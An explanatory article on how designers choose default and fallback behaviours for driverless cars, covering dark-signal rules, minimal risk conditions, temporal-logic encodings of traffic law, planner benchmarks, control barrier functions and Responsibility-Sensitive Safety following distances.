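# Designing default behaviours for automated systems from traffic rules, social norms and human limits

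## What is a default behaviour, and where does its content come from?

A default behaviour is what an automated system does when no more specific instruction applies, or when it cannot carry on as planned. Most machines that move near people have several. A lift that loses power clamps its brakes and stays where it is. A goods train with a burst brake pipe stops, because air pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off. Engineers chose these responses in advance, assuming that nobody would be free to choose well at the time.

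In ordinary software, a default is a setting that applies until the user changes it, like the font in a word processor. Passengers and patients can seldom change the defaults in driverless cars, care robots and medical pumps, and a pedestrian in front of a driverless car never agreed to use it. These defaults work as norms, which are written or unwritten rules about what one must, must not or may do in a given situation.

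### Three defaults at one dark junction

When a driverless car nears a city junction where a power cut has put out the traffic lights, existing law already covers the situation. Under the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, drivers must stop as if there were stop signs in all directions, then go on cautiously when it is safe. This rule is a default, meaning it applies when the driver has no special information about the case. New York's statute on failed signals, the New York State Senate's *Traffic-control signals; malfunction* (2014), has much the same rule but includes an exception. Drivers must stop "except when directed to proceed by a police officer". Logicians call a stated exception that overrides a default a defeater, and in everyday English it usually begins with "unless".

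A person or machine has to classify a situation before applying a rule to it. For example, *CA AB2761*, a California Legislature bill from the 2017–18 session, summarises existing state law as requiring drivers to stop at an inoperative signal and then proceed with caution. The bill proposed a separate provision for another kind of broken signal, a light stuck on red, where a driver who had stopped could proceed if no green came within "a reasonable period of time".

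The software may be uncertain how to sort a situation. Suppose the car's cameras register no lit lamp. The signal may be dead, or low sun may be washing it out. A person in a bright vest may be directing traffic or merely crossing the road. Nothing on the car has failed and the rule for dark signals is clear, but the software cannot establish with enough confidence that the rule applies. Its designers therefore need a default for such cases, which could be to proceed on the best guess, wait, or send for help. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat dark signals as four-way stops but "may occasionally request a confirmation check". SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, uses the term remote assistance for this kind of help, in which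 a distant human supplies information or advice while the vehicle continues to drive itself. In one of its examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and an assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

Suppose instead that a computing module fails as the car approaches the line. The rule for dark signals no longer helps much, because the car cannot finish its trip. It needs a fallback, the default that takes over when a fault occurs, information is lost or the car leaves the conditions its developers planned for. SAE International describes a typical fallback in which the vehicle turns on its hazard flashers, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for emergency assistance.

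These cases can look identical to a bystander. A car stopped at a dark junction may be giving way in its turn, waiting for an answer from a control room, or broken down. The remedies differ, since a badly chosen rule needs redrafting, a slow answer calls for more staff or better perception, and a breakdown calls for spare hardware. The defaults also depend on one another, because a car that waits for advice needs another default in case the advice never comes.

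### The vocabulary of fallback

SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes a taxonomy known in the industry as J3016. It is voluntary and intended to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". Laws, standards and research papers still use its terms, four of which recur throughout the subject.

The dynamic driving task (DDT) covers steering, braking, watching the road and responding to it, but not choosing the destination. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software "collectively capable of performing the entire DDT on a sustained basis". Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its developers designed it for, such as types of road, weather, time of day and speed. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour.

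In the same vocabulary, fallback is the response to a failure that affects driving or to an exit from the ODD. Either a person takes over the driving, or the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition (MRC), "a stable, stopped condition" that makes a collision less likely "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". Responsibility for fallback depends on the level of automation. At Level 3 the ADS drives, but a person in the vehicle or at a remote station must stay ready to take over. At Level 4 the ADS must be able to reach an MRC on its own.

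Fallbacks have many triggers, and many of them involve no defect. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly thirty for privately owned cars. Some arise inside the operational design domain (ODD), including hardware faults, a lost radio connection, flash ice and local fog. Others arise at its edge, for example when the car leaves the ODD and the driver does not take over. A further group covers what the designers had not considered, including misbehaving passengers and unforeseen combinations of events.

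The definition of an MRC requires the vehicle to stop but does not specify where. Under J3016, the car may stop in its current path, leave the active lanes, or drive back to a depot, depending on the failure and the surroundings. International rules also leave this open. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on UN requirements for such systems. According to that guidance, the requirements set out when a vehicle must reach an MRC, but not how it gets there or what the end state must be. The examples range from stopping in lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. Stanford CIS (2022) details the dispute over whether stopping in a live traffic lane should count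 as an MRC at all, and the term itself may soon change from "minimal risk condition" to "mitigated risk condition".

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

Stopping is an attractive fallback because a stationary machine has no momentum and few decisions left to make. Engineers call a design fail-safe when a failure leads to a state they judge safe. The classic example is a train, which can brake to a halt while signals hold other trains back.

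An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so designers duplicate the parts that matter. If an engine or a flight computer fails, the remaining ones have to keep the aircraft flying until it reaches a runway. This is fail-operational design, in which the system keeps providing its function, or at least a minimum of it, despite the fault. An insulin pump fits neither pattern neatly, because it can stop safely only for a limited time. A pause in delivery protects a person whose blood sugar is falling too low, but someone whose body makes no insulin comes to harm if the pump stays stopped.

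*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that engineers use terms such as "fail-operational" and "fail-safe" in several senses. For some, a fail-operational system keeps its full function after a fault; for others, it keeps a core function just long enough to reach a defined state, then gives up normal operation. One pair of safety researchers use "fail-safe" for a system "designed not to fail". The paper also cites two useful clarifications from outside the car industry. Hermann Kopetz, who writes on real-time computing, points out that the safe state belongs to the controlled object, not to the computer that controls it. The International Atomic Energy Agency adds that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. For example, braking to a standstill when sensors fail may be fail-safe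 for a car in an empty car park, but could kill someone on a level crossing.

Kopetz's remark also explains why a driverless car needs both fail-safe and fail-operational design. The vehicle as a whole can be fail-safe because it can stop at the roadside. But it has to keep sensing and steering after a fault to get there, so its computers and power supply need to be fail-operational for at least that long. SAE International gives the examples of a backup power source that keeps the vehicle running until it reaches its MRC and a redundant computing module that takes over from a failed one.

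Reaching an MRC does not guarantee safety either. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) use the definition of a safe state from Stolte's group, a state in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", and note that a vehicle can reach an MRC and still pose more risk than people accept. Kröger and Brettin agree, and describe the MRC as the least risky state available at the time. Deciding whether the remaining risk is reasonable takes a judgement, even when measurement can show which state carries the least risk.

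### Why a default is normative

A designer who chooses a default distributes risk, delay and inconvenience among people who did not choose it and mostly do not know that it exists. When a faulty car halts in its lane, its passengers avoid whatever harm the fault might have caused, but the driver behind faces some risk of a rear-end collision and everyone further back waits. If the car pulls over across a cycle lane, cyclists bear part of the risk. A car that waits for confirmation by default is more cautious but delays other road users.

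The burdens can be quite mundane. Fortune (2025) reported a San Francisco resident's account of finding five driverless taxis crowding the junction outside his apartment during the blackout of December 2025. His own ride-hail driver "had to swerve through them" to collect him. Burdens also fall on public services. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles. Smith gives no figure for the subsidy, but the work falls on people whom the developer does not employ.

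Stopping is a form of inaction, and people do not seem to regard inaction by a robot as neutral. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) cites an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues on robots in life-and-death dilemmas. Participants expected a robot to act, and they put more blame on it for failing to act. The dilemmas were hypothetical and far from everyday traffic, so the finding is only suggestive for a car at a dead signal, but it counts against treating inaction as a choice that needs no defence.

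Dignum holds that "design is never value free" and recommends that designers write their values down in a hierarchy, with general values at the top, norms that serve them in the middle, and technical requirements that implement the norms at the bottom. For the dark junction, the values might be safety and fair treatment of other road users. The norm would be that everyone stops and takes turns. The requirements would be that the software stops the car at the line, logs the order in which vehicles arrive and yields to those that came first. Reading up the hierarchy shows the reason for each line of the specification. It also shows where the designers made choices, since a team that cared more about traffic flow could derive a shorter wait from the same traffic law.

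### Law, custom and the body

Designers draw the content of defaults from three main sources. Traffic law is the most explicit, with rules such as the duty to stop at a dead signal. But even traffic law depends on human judgement, because it contains words such as "cautiously" and "reasonable" that drivers interpret easily but programmers have to replace with numbers.

Social norms cover much of what the law leaves out. For example, a driver may flash the headlamps to invite another to overtake, and SAE International mentions this gesture among the cues that other people can give an ADS. The meaning depends on custom and can vary from place to place, and the flash may equally be a warning.

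Default behaviours also have to fit the limits of human physiology, which neither law nor custom can change. A person who has been reading in a Level 3 car needs time to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel, so the ADS must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover.

Several disciplines help turn traffic rules, social norms and human limits into behaviour. Engineers use formal logic to state a rule precisely enough for a computer to check whether a vehicle followed it. They especially use temporal logic, which can express what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. Control theory provides methods for choosing steering and braking commands that keep the system within a safe region and able to stop safely. Norm synthesis automatically generates norms that let many agents, such as cars at a junction, act without conflict.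 Participatory design involves the people a system affects in deciding how it behaves and which risks and delays they will accept from it.

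## How is a traffic rule written for people turned into one a machine can check?

A driver who reads "do not cross a solid line" already knows which lines count, which part of the car must stay behind them, and roughly when a police officer would overlook a breach. For a program to check the rule, someone has to define all of this in quantities the program can measure. Planning software can then check a manoeuvre against the rule before the car makes it, and an investigator can check a recording after a crash.

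### From legal text to formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translate a traffic rule into a formula in four steps. First, they collect the relevant law from statutes and court decisions. Second, they restate the rule in exact but ordinary language, so that lawyers can still correct it. Third, they extract the restatement's predicates, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the two cars are in the same lane". Finally, they join the predicates into a formula.

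Most of the difficulty lies in defining a rule's terms. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues separate "codification", which captures a rule's logical structure, from "concretisation", which defines its words in metres and seconds. One of their German rules forbids a driver who pulls out to overtake from endangering anyone behind. This is easy to codify as "whenever overtaking begins, no follower is endangered". To define "endangered", they used court decisions and legal commentaries, which allow the manoeuvre if the follower can slow down safely without a collision. They therefore replaced the word with a condition on the distance between the cars.

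Researchers often write the formula in temporal logic, because many traffic rules concern order and duration. Three operators do much of the work:

- "Always p", written G(p), holds if p is true at every moment from now on. Speed limits and prohibitions have this form.
- "Eventually p", written F(p), holds if p is true at some moment from now on. A driver who overtakes must eventually return to the original lane.
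- "p until q", written p U q, holds if q becomes true at some moment and p is true at every moment before that. A car at a red light stays behind the line until the light turns green.

Metric temporal logic attaches time limits to these operators, so that "eventually" can become "within three seconds". Some versions can also refer to earlier moments. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) expresses the stop-sign rule as a requirement that any car passing the stop line must earlier have stood still in front of it for a set time. In the paper's tests, the car had to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line, but both figures are parameters that the user chooses.

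Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) explain in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* that signal temporal logic can give the degree to which a trajectory keeps or breaks a rule, as well as a yes-or-no verdict. This number, called the robustness, is positive when the trajectory keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it, and its size is the margin. It distinguishes a car that strayed a centimetre over the line from one that drove down the wrong side of the road, which a yes-or-no verdict does not.

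The calculation starts from simple comparisons. If a rule requires at least 50 metres and the car leaves 62, the margin is 12 metres. "Not" flips the margin's sign. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, since both conditions must hold, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time and "eventually" the largest. For "p until q", the program takes the smaller of two values at each moment when q could take over, q's margin at that moment and p's lowest margin before it, and then keeps the largest result.

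### The solid line, worked through

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists twenty rules from German court decisions on the solid white line. Several determine what a program must measure. A driver may cross a solid line at the edge of the carriageway but not one in the centre, so the program must first tell the two apart. Driving on the line is forbidden as well as crossing it. Neither the body of the vehicle nor its cargo may stick out over the centre line, so measuring from the wheels would be wrong.

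The rule might be restated exactly as "while a solid centre line runs to the left of the car, the car's leftmost point stays to the right of the line". This needs one quantity, the clearance between that point and the line, and one predicate, "inside", which is true when the clearance is positive. The formula is G(inside).

Now suppose that a car has broken down in the lane. Many drivers would steer round it, over the line. The German list is not much help here, since it allows crossing "only in exceptional cases" and does not define them. For the sake of the example, let the exception apply when a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the nearest oncoming vehicle is more than 100 metres away:

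G(inside or (blocked and free))

"Blocked" needs a definition. A natural choice is that a stationary vehicle is in front of the car in the same lane. Maierhofer's group count one vehicle as in front of another when its rear bumper is ahead of the other's front bumper, and the first draft below uses their definition of "in front of".

The table covers six seconds in which an invented car, travelling at 5 metres a second, passes a stalled one. The gap to an oncoming car shrinks by 20 metres a second. To make the margins comparable, one unit is 100 metres of spare gap for "free" and 1 metre for clearance. "Blocked" is not a distance, so its value is plus infinity when true and minus infinity when false.

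| Second | Clearance to line (m) | Front bumper to stalled car's rear (m) | Gap to oncoming car (m) | Margin, no exception | Margin, first draft | Margin, second draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 18 | 220 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 13 | 200 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 8 | 180 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 160 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −2 | 140 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
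| 5 | −0.6 | −7 | 120 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.3 | −12 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole run | | | | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

Without the exception, the car breaks the rule by up to 0.8 metres. The first draft of the exception gives the same result. The formula's structure is correct, but its "in front" predicate becomes false too early. At second 4, the car has drawn level with the stalled one, so the permission ends while the car is still over the line.

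In the second draft, "blocked" stays true until the car's rear bumper has cleared the stalled car's front bumper. With both cars 4.5 metres long, that happens between seconds 5 and 6. The run now satisfies the rule with a margin of 0.2. This lowest value occurs at second 5, when the car is still over the line and the oncoming car is only 20 metres beyond the required distance. A planner could run the same calculation on several paths and prefer one that returns the car to its lane sooner.

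The example still has a serious gap, because its table doesn't distinguish a stalled car from one that has stopped for oncoming traffic before turning left. One of the German rules forbids crossing the line to pass a car that is waiting to turn.

### Which rules researchers have formalised

Early work aimed to determine who was to blame for a collision. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff formalised some of the motorway rules in the Vienna Convention, the treaty on which many national traffic codes are based. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. They argued that a vehicle cannot be responsible for a collision if it provably obeys the rules at all times.

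The 2017 study covered three rules on overtaking from the German code. The researchers used Isabelle to prove that their test for a safe distance was correct, then generated the checking program from the verified definitions. They tried it on a single overtaking manoeuvre produced by a motion planner, not on recorded traffic. The manoeuvre kept two rules and broke the third, which requires drivers to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". The formula required the vehicle to merge whenever it was safe, and only then, but the planner did not merge at every safe moment. When the researchers required only that any merging be safe, the manoeuvre passed. This weaker rule drops the duty to return promptly, and they suggest that a logic with durations could express a less rigid version of that duty.

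In a 2020 paper, Maierhofer's group set out nine rules for German interstates and checked eight of them on short recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on real roads. About 63% of the vehicles kept a safe following distance, 78% kept to the speed rule and 95% avoided unnecessary braking. Only 37% kept every rule tested. All the vehicles kept three other rules, but this means little because none of them stopped, reversed or needed to form an emergency lane in the recordings.

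These figures could mean that most drivers break the law within a few seconds of observation, or that the formulas are stricter than the law in practice. The second explanation is possible given the thresholds. The researchers defined "slightly" faster than the traffic to the left as less than 20 kilometres an hour faster, and counted braking as abrupt beyond 2 metres per second squared. But they were lenient on following distance, assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. A longer, more human reaction time would have put even more drivers in breach.

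The intersection paper adds five rules, covering stop signs, traffic lights, right-before-left, priority signs and left turns, and tests them on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. At two real junctions, nearly everyone gave way correctly, and about 90% kept the stop-sign rule. That 90% includes vehicles that never passed a stop sign, which were the majority, so compliance among those that did was lower. Vehicles that broke the rule tended to roll through slowly or to stop on or just past the line. In the simulated scenes, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

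An inactive traffic light has no effect in the formulas, so priority signs or the right-before-left rule apply instead of the all-way stop that California requires. The formulas also leave out police officers' signals, pedestrians, cyclists and blocked views.

In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They left out some that make no sense for a driverless car, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others. For example, a single rule on headlights and fog lights became two, one for when visibility drops and one for when it clears. The car sends the program its information about the scene and its planned actions. The program returns every action the Highway Code gives for that situation,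 marked "must" if it has legal force and "should" if it is advice.

The researchers tested this in three small simulated scenes, with no recorded traffic. One simulated car followed all the advice. Another, which they called "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the "must" rules. It stopped at red lights and overtook safely, but stayed in the overtaking lane afterwards. It also turned right in front of oncoming traffic. The researchers would have failed it in a driving test, although it met every specific legal duty in the program.

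In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) focused on the Highway Code's junction rules (170 to 183). They wrote them in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software can convert to Prolog, so that drivers and vehicles could in principle use the same text. They too tested the rules only in simulation. A simulated roadside monitor flags any vehicle that enters on red, and a separate program then handles exceptions by checking whether the vehicle had permission. Entering on red counts as a punishable violation for an ordinary car and a mitigated one for an ambulance.

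In Australia, Hanif Bhuiyan and colleagues encoded Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic expresses obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means that one rule can override another. In the solid-line example, a default rule would forbid crossing, a second rule would permit it when a stalled car blocks the lane, and a further statement would give the second rule priority. Adding an exception for roadworks would then take one more rule, without rewriting the original formula. According to Collenette and colleagues, the Queensland team simulated several overtaking scenarios and had experts in the field interpret the results.

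These projects show a trade-off between covering many rules and testing them well. The UK project went through an entire code but tested its rules only in toy scenes, while little more than a dozen of the German formulas were tested on recorded traffic.

### What resists translation

Some legal terms are vague on purpose. Zin and colleagues point out that drafters choose wording such as "reasonable distance", "safe manner" and "due care" so that a rule can fit many contexts. Maierhofer and colleagues add that vague terms help courts, which must be able to decide cases when evidence is missing. A vehicle that records its surroundings can supply some of the missing evidence, but the rules must still fit many contexts.

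Engineers can replace a vague term with a number, as with the three-second stop, but they then make a small piece of law themselves. They can also leave the term open. The UK program requires the car to show consideration for others, but Collenette and colleagues did not try to define consideration. They suggest that following the "should" rules may serve as a partial substitute, which fits how their morally bankrupt car behaved.

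Silent exceptions are harder to find, because nothing in the text marks them. In the German interstate rules, the formula for stopping lets a vehicle stand still only in congestion or behind another standing vehicle, and the restatement extends the ban to the shoulder. A driverless car that develops a fault, pulls onto the shoulder and reaches its minimal risk condition would therefore break the rule. A human reader would treat a breakdown as an obvious exception, but the formula has no term for one. A rule can also leave out a restriction that people expect. The Highway Code lets drivers leave their headlights off at night on lit streets, but Collenette and colleagues observe that a car that did so would worry other road users.

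Sensors cannot detect some of the relevant facts. Cameras can show that a car is stationary, but often not whether it has broken down or is waiting to turn. In one example, Collenette and colleagues have the car report that all its passengers are wearing seat belts and that it can read a number plate. They assume that these reports are true, and Sartor and colleagues also assume that sensor readings are correct. If such inputs are wrong, a checker can give a wrong verdict even when its logic has been proved correct.

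A rule can also depend on future events, which a car cannot observe while driving. One of the interstate rules forbids moving into the rightmost lane when a vehicle ahead is about to join from a ramp, and its formula contains "eventually on the main carriageway". An investigator can check later in the recording whether the other vehicle joined, but a moving car has to predict this, so it is less certain that the rule applies when it has to decide about changing lanes.

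### Translation by language models

Manas and colleagues note that researchers often start with a subset of a traffic code because translating all of it by hand is slow. Language models could do some of this work. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system that keeps a person involved while using GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to turn rules from the German code and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic.

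Zin's team tried to automate the translation. They gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 model well behind today's best, the twenty solid-line rules and asked for Prolog code. Their own method used a single prompt with four stages, in which the model had to identify who does what under which conditions, describe the implied road scene, map the result to predicates, and write the code with a short explanation. Human assessors marked 15 of the 20 translations correct. When the model instead received worked examples and translated directly, it got 12 right from ordinary English and 11 from a simplified, more logical English.

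The lead is three or four rules, too few to show how the methods would compare on a whole traffic code. The errors are more informative. In a rule about a lane marked for going straight ahead or turning left, the direct translation changed "or" to "and". Another rule bans drivers from beginning to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, and no method captured the link between the narrow lane and the ban. The model often handled an explicit "unless", but did not consistently record which of two conflicting rules takes priority. It tended to turn instructions like "stop until the light turns green" into flat prohibitions, since basic Prolog has no operator for "until". A stronger model might avoid the first two kinds of mistake, but the missing operator is a limit of the target language. Zin and colleagues also doubt that a model can supply a number for "safe"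 without outside data or a policy decision.

Manas and colleagues instead describe a system in which software retrieves the relevant traffic law while the car is driving, and a language model interprets it for the planner. For example, when the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the model infers that the car should stop. This system handles differences between regions more easily, but it has no fixed formula that an outsider could inspect in advance.

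### How well planners obey signs

Checkable rules can also be used to test planners, the software that chooses a car's path and speed. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) provides automatic checkers for 34 traffic signs and places the signs on real Moscow street layouts in a simulator. Its 29 types of scenario, with 5,800 test scenes in all, are designed so that a planner would not obey a sign just by chance. In the routing scenes, for example, the forbidden road is the shortest way to the destination.

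The main score is the share of runs in which the car both obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Counting obedience alone would reward a car that crashed or got stuck before its obedience was really tested. Standard planners scored between 2.9% and 9.0%. CaRL, a planner trained by trial and error, scored lowest, though it would have ranked near the top in a conventional test because it reached its destination in 73.7% of runs, more than any other standard planner.

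The result shows that ordinary training had taught these planners very little about signs. It does not show that they understood the signs and disregarded them, because they had no explicit access to the sign rules. The researchers then gave one planner, PlanT-2, the signs as input and trained it further on successful, rule-abiding runs. Its score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. In a paired test, hiding the identity of the signs from the retrained planner reduced its score from 72.8% to 15.4%, so the improvement depended on the signs.

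In most of its remaining failures, the retrained planner obeyed the sign but did not arrive, for instance because it collided or left the road. This happened in 24.7% of runs, while it broke the sign's rule in only 3.4%. It complied least often at crosswalks and roundabouts, about 81% of the time, where it has to respond to other people. Even the best planner with the rules built in as hard limits on its actions scored only 80.0%.

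Real driving would probably be harder. The simulator gives each planner the correct sign, so planners never have to read one through glare or behind branches, and most scenes test one rule at a time. The benchmark also covers only duties that come from a sign, so it doesn't test what to do at a junction where the traffic lights have failed.

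## How can a controller guarantee that a safe fallback always exists?

A car can obey every rule and still be certain to crash. At 20 metres a second, a car whose brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second squared (m/s²) needs 25 metres to stop. If a wall is 20 metres ahead, braking can no longer prevent a crash. The car needed to start braking at least a quarter of a second earlier. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: actions that seem acceptable now can make a later failure unavoidable.

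Controllers usually guarantee a safe fallback by taking an action only if one will still be available afterwards. If a car starts with a safe fallback and follows this rule, it always has one. Control theorists express this with an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. For a car approaching a wall, the set contains every combination of speed and distance from which full braking stops the car in time. At 20 m/s, a car 30 metres from the wall is inside the set, but a car 20 metres away is not.

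Many systems use two controllers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) outlines the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller normally drives and a simpler, verified one takes over when safety is threatened. It is difficult to switch early enough to stay safe without switching too often.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h gives every state x of the system a number. The safe set contains the states where h(x) is at least 0, and h is 0 on its boundary. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the mathematician Nagumo. In the 1940s he showed that, under mild conditions, a system stays inside such a set if and only if h is not falling at any point on the boundary.

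Nagumo's condition puts no limit on a system until it reaches the boundary. Some later methods went to the other extreme and did not let h fall anywhere in the safe set. Under a speed limit, that would mean a car could never speed up. The modern condition is a compromise:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that equals 0 when h is 0 and increases with h. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. The limit on how fast it may fall tightens as the system approaches the boundary, where h must not fall at all.

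Suppose the speed limit is 14 m/s and h = 14 − v, where v is the car's speed. When the car accelerates at a rate a, h falls at the same rate, so dh/dt = −a. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes −a ≥ −0.5(14 − v), or

a ≤ 0.5(14 − v)

At 12 m/s, the car may therefore accelerate at no more than 1 m/s². If it always accelerates as hard as the condition allows, the gap between its speed and the limit shrinks from 2 m/s to about 0.7 m/s after two seconds and 0.3 m/s after four, but never reaches zero.

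A safety filter applies this condition to the commands of an ordinary planner. It chooses the command u that satisfies the condition and is closest to the planned one, minimising (u − u_planned)². If the planned acceleration is 2 m/s² at a speed of 12 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s². It leaves a planned acceleration of 0.4 m/s², or any braking, unchanged. When there are several commands to adjust, such as steering and throttle, the filter solves a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve in real time.

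The choice of α determines how early the filter steps in. The table compares α(h) = 0.5h with a more permissive α(h) = 2h.

| Speed (m/s) | h | Highest acceleration with 0.5h (m/s²) | Highest acceleration with 2h (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 13 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |

If the planner keeps commanding 2 m/s², the cautious filter starts intervening above 10 m/s and the permissive one above 13 m/s. Both keep the car within the limit, so the choice between them affects comfort and margin for error. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats this choice as a single setting that ranges from a bare check that the next state is safe to a damped supervisor that intervenes early.

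In the last row, the car is already going too fast, perhaps because of a measurement error, so the filter commands braking. Ames and colleagues proved that, in general, a controller that satisfies the condition keeps the system in the safe set and brings it back if a disturbance pushes it out. The linear α used here is still common, for example in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026).

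### Limited brakes and backup manoeuvres

A speed limit is easy to enforce, because a car can always stop accelerating. Keeping a safe distance from a wall is harder. The distance changes at a rate of minus the car's speed, so a condition on that rate does not include the brake command. Ames and colleagues differentiate again, until acceleration appears, and then limit a combination of the distance and its rate of change. They used this method to make a simulated two-legged robot place each foot on a stepping stone.

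A constraint on positions alone does not guarantee that the controller will have a command that can prevent a later violation, as *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) calls this the main limitation of barrier-based filters. Once the optimisation problem includes the real limits of the brakes and steering, it can easily become infeasible, which means that no command satisfies every constraint.

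One solution is to build the barrier from an emergency manoeuvre that the car can certainly perform. For the wall, the manoeuvre is full braking at 8 m/s², and h is the distance that would remain if the car began it now:

h = D − v²/16

where D is the current distance. While the car brakes fully, h stays constant, so full braking always satisfies the barrier condition as long as h is not negative. With α(h) = 0.5h, a car at 20 m/s can hold its speed 65 metres from the wall. At that speed it must brake at 4 m/s² if the wall is 45 metres away and at the full 8 m/s² if it is 25 metres away.

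Complicated systems may not have such a simple formula, but a computer can simulate the manoeuvre instead. Kim and colleagues compare three filters that do this. Backup CBF changes the planned command as little as possible while keeping the system in states where the backup would still work. Model Predictive Shielding simulates one short step of the plan followed by the backup. If the simulation ends safely, the system takes that step of the plan. Otherwise, it starts the backup. The third filter, gatekeeper, searches for the latest moment the system could still switch from the plan to the backup.

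The search matters because a backup can be unsafe when the plan is safe. Suppose a car is steering round a parked lorry, and its only backup is to brake in a straight line. If it braked halfway through, it might hit the lorry, though finishing the manoeuvre would be safe. Model Predictive Shielding would therefore reject the plan. If gatekeeper searches far enough ahead, it finds that the car can switch to braking after passing the lorry, and allows it to continue. Kim and colleagues proved that gatekeeper allows the plan in every state where Model Predictive Shielding does, and sometimes in others.

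### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Unlike a wall, other drivers move, so a car also needs assumptions about how they will behave. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that expresses these assumptions as numbers. All three worked at Mobileye, a driving technology company.

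"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a proof of safety because road testing would take too long. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving. To show statistically that a machine is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and then start again after any change to the planning software.

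RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. It cannot rule out every crash, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base RSS on the legal duty of care, which they turn into five rules about rear-end collisions, cutting in, right of way, poor visibility and avoiding a crash when the car can do so safely.

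The rule against hitting someone from behind leads to a minimum following distance. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front one brakes at 8 m/s², the assumed maximum. The rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during the 1 second it takes to respond, and then it brakes at 4 m/s² or more.

- During the response time, the rear car travels 20 metres, plus 1 metre because it is accelerating. Its speed is now 22 m/s.
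- Braking from 22 m/s at 4 m/s² takes another 22²/(2 × 4) = 60.5 metres.
- The front car stops after 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The rear car needs 81.5 metres and the front car's own braking distance provides 25 of them, so the gap must be at least 56.5 metres. In general,

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at b or more and the front car at B or less. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

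The calculation only compares where the cars stop, which is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so if a gap remains at the end, the cars never collided.

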